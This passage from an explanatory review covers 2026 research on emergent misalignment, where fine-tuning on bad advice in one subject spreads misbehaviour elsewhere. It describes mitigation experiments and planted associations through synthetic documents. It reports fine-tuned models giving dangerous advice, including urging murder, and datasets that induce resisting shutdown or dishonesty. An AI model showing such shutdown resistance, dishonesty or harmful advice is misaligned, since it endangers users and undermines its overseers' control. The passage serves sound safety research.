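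In these experiments, the training loss rewards bad answers on one subject and doesn't count answers on any other. The experiments therefore measure how far coupling spreads a change when the loss neither rewards nor penalizes the spread.

### Bad advice on one subject only

Suppose a model trains on bad medical advice. It can fit the data by learning to give bad advice about medicine only, or by learning to give bad advice about everything. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, produced the narrow one by penalising changes in the model's answers elsewhere:

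loss = training loss + λ · D

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's probabilities and the original model's. One version is the sum of new · log(new / old) over all tokens. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new one gives them 0.88 and 0.12, D is about 0.002. If the new one gives them 0.5 each, D is 0.51. The penalty is zero on subjects outside the training data as long as the model answers as before, so the model can still learn the bad medical advice.

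The narrow solution therefore exists, but training reaches the general one more easily. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, the general solution is more stable and needs a smaller weight change, measured by its length. It also consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training data, according to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post about a student project at Georgia Tech. Training the narrow solution a little more without the penalty made the misalignment general again.

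A model with two weights behaves much the same way. The first weight affects bad advice on every subject, and the second affects it only on medical questions. Suppose the output gradient is (1, 0.5) for a medical question and (1, 0) for any other question, and training should raise the bad-advice score on medical questions by 1.

| Solution | Weight change | Length | Medical questions | Other questions |
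|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Narrow | (0, 2) | 2.00 | +1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the medical questions alone finds the general solution. To change the medical score alone, the narrow solution needs a weight change 2.24 times as long, because the two gradients have a cosine of 0.89. This model may also explain why the narrow solution is fragile. Even from that solution, another step on a medical question changes the first weight twice as much as the second, so the score on other questions rises by 0.8 when the medical score rises by 1. The usual loss keeps producing such steps because the network never quite matches its training answers.

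This experiment is the closest there is to a direct test of whether training tends to produce a general change rather than an isolated one. Unlike the panda comparison, it keeps the model, the training data and the variable the same, and both solutions fit the data. The result supports the coupling argument, but the narrow solution still covers a whole subject, so it is far less isolated than an odd answer to one prompt. The researchers also needed a penalty to find the narrow solution, so we don't know how long ordinary training would take to find it, if it ever would.

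Changing the step-size schedule doesn't seem to help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using various step-size schedules. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but gave clearly better answers on other subjects. With 24 test questions, some pairs of runs differed by as much as 19 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was about 4 points, so the apparent exceptions were mostly noise. Across these runs, a lower training loss usually went with worse answers on other subjects.

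### Adding examples that oppose the spread

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to stop emergent misalignment during training. They used four datasets of bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. They also trained models on harmless tasks to see whether each method hindered ordinary learning.

| Method | Stops broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Still learns the narrow misbehaviour | Gives coherent answers |
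|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the training data | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Adding an "evil" direction to the model's activities | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Telling the model to be evil | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Mixing in random safe examples | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Mixing in selected safe examples | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The KL penalty applies to the fine-tuning data, unlike a penalty on data about other subjects. It opposes the change that training on the fine-tuning data would produce, so it unsurprisingly blocks the narrow misbehaviour too. It also made a synthetic arithmetic task harder to learn.

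The second and third methods push the model towards bad behaviour during training and remove the push afterwards. This may work because the model then already gives the bad answer a high probability, so the prediction gap is small and so is the update. In reinforcement learning, however, adding an evil trait could stop the model from learning its task at all.

The last two methods add the kind of ordinary examples on which the coupling argument relies. To select useful ones, Kaczér and colleagues compared the loss of several deliberately misaligned models with the loss of the aligned model:

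selection score = (average misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

The small number ε keeps a very low aligned loss from inflating the score. Ignoring ε, an example with a misaligned loss of 3.0 and an aligned loss of 1.5 scores 1, while one with losses of 2.1 and 2.0 scores only 0.05. A general shift towards misalignment greatly raises the loss on the first example and barely changes it on the second. Only the first can strongly oppose the shift, so a random sample that consists mostly of examples like the second offers little protection. The researchers also left out refusals, because too many of them made the model's other answers less coherent.

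With the selected examples, the model learned the bad behaviour on the subject where it was taught and mostly kept its good behaviour elsewhere. A suitable mixture of data can therefore produce a narrow fault where ordinary fine-tuning would have produced a general one. The other examples in the mixture can suppress a fault or teach the model to limit it to one subject.

### How far the misalignment spreads

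Some critics think the spread is much weaker than the name suggests. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to the questions that Betley and colleagues featured most prominently. One critic points out that the rate was 5.7% on questions they had fixed in advance, about the same as the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests. One of the Qwen models had a rate of 4 to 5% on both sets. Later datasets had stronger effects, but they consisted of advice in plain English, like many of the test questions. The critic concluded that misalignment spreads quite easily from one topic of advice to another, but only weakly from code to advice.

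A researcher who worked on the later datasets replied that the jump between subjects is large even within advice. A model that has learned to recommend the wrong vitamin may tell a user to start a pyramid scheme or murder her husband. The two sides mostly agree about the results but disagree about how different two subjects must be for the spread between them to count as broad.

The scoring can also exaggerate the effect. The Georgia Tech students fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, and the usual automatic judge rated some of the answers as misaligned. Many of these answers reflected habits from the training data rather than bad values. A model trained on fiction answered a question about diving safety with a rambling story, and models trained to produce structured data answered in database code. When the students described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore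 such habits, the rates of misalignment fell. The models trained on fiction and finance still showed traces of misalignment on some types of question.

A researcher on the original study replied in the comments that he had checked answers by hand and that the judge had instructions to ignore irrelevant code. He also argued that careful scoring matters more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for showing that the effect exists.

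The students' objection weakens the claim that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil character, but not the evidence for coupling. A model that answers a safety question with fiction still shows the effects of its training where they don't belong.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tracks eight behaviours separately and compares each model with its original version and with models trained on harmless data. A single misalignment rate measures the overall size of the effect reasonably well, so the effect isn't merely a product of scoring, but models with similar rates can misbehave in very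 different ways.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how emergent misalignment fades as prompts get further from the training data. They fine-tuned six models in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the same prompts and recorded its activations. They defined a prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the average activations for the training prompts.

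After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. This correlation is across groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation between single prompts. It comes from whichever layer gave the best result, but the pattern held across many layers. This fits the kernel formula for a network with one hidden layer, where overlap between two inputs' hidden activities adds to the coupling between them.

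The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. For each fine-tuned model, they also computed the direction in its activations that separates misaligned answers from others. For one model, the directions after training on medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

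These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning flips a single switch that makes a model evil. When the researchers used prompts instead of fine-tuning to make a model act evil, its answers showed no relation to distance. Fine-tuning behaves more like an update whose effect weakens as inputs become less similar to the training data, and "general" misalignment means something different for each dataset.

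### Associations from earlier training

Another objection is that the misalignment comes mainly from what a model learned before fine-tuning. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about malicious characters, and its safety training may be so shallow that any further training can damage it. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted ones caused more.

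Prompts that drew worse answers from a misaligned model also tended to draw worse answers from its pretrained version, which has had no safety training. But the correlation was only about 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation. The activations a prompt produced before fine-tuning were a better predictor, accounting for 20 to 50%. If those activations fully determined the scores, training one model on different datasets would give each prompt nearly the same score, but the scores varied more than that.

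Fine-tuning changed the activities for training prompts and test prompts in similar directions. In a middle layer, the more a test prompt's activities overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two changed. This overlap accounted for 84% of the differences between prompts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for only 26%. All comparisons of this kind used Qwen models.

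In the kernel formula, the earlier associations and the update work together, though the objection treats them as competing causes. The fine-tuning data determine how the update changes outputs on the training examples, and the weights left by earlier training determine how that change carries over to other inputs.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed this by creating an association themselves. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated traits and trained a model on them together with ordinary web text. One such character loves owls and acacia trees, another explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships, and a third studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to show only one of the two traits.

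Training on the documents alone didn't produce the second trait, and fine-tuning alone produced only the first. After both, the model showed the second trait in 23 to 93% of its answers. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck also began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

A model with two weights shows how documents can change a side effect of fine-tuning without changing any answer beforehand. Let p be how strongly the model acts like the owl-lover when nobody has mentioned the character, and let q be how strongly it connects the character with acacias. Its score for owls is p, and its score for acacias is p · q. Both weights start at 0. Documents that name the character can raise q to 0.9 without changing p, so both scores stay at 0. While p is 0, the gradients of the scores with respect to (p, q) are (1, 0) for owls and (q, 0) for acacias,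 so the kernel between them is q, which the documents have raised from 0 to 0.9. Fine-tuning on owls then raises p to 1, which raises the acacia score to 0.9.

The associations can form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document linked whisky with rubber ducks, but after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to questions about drinks. In the versions with the other two characters, the third trait appeared in 100% and 71% of answers.

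The researchers also fine-tuned the model on similar traits, such as a love of cats or eagles instead of owls, and the second trait then appeared in at most 10% of answers. This suggests that the link is specific, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the owl case. The instructions for writing those documents included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the model may have learned this exception from the documents along with the link itself. All the documents also presented the link as established fact, which ordinary text rarely does so consistently.

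### Side effects that people don't expect

The associations in a real model come from so much text that nobody can list them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 questions and answers that change a model's behaviour on other subjects. The eight target behaviours included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still produced their target behaviour according to a second, stronger judge.

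The researchers had tuned the datasets on one model with 1.7 billion weights, but 72% of them also worked on all five other models tested, three from the same family and two from another. Subliminal learning, by contrast, largely fails between models built on different base models. The associations behind many of these side effects therefore seem common to models trained on similar text. The datasets with the least predictable effects transferred least often, with 53% working on all five models, compared with 84% of those with the most predictable effects.

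People are poor at guessing these effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and tried to name a behaviour that each one produced. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but it often answered "resisting shutdown". That answer was correct for 67% of the datasets, so giving it every time would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did.

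Many of the effects are small, and some disappear when the same model trains on the same data again. We also can't use the collection to estimate how often ordinary data have surprising side effects, because the searches looked for datasets that do. But such effects also occur without a search. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest.
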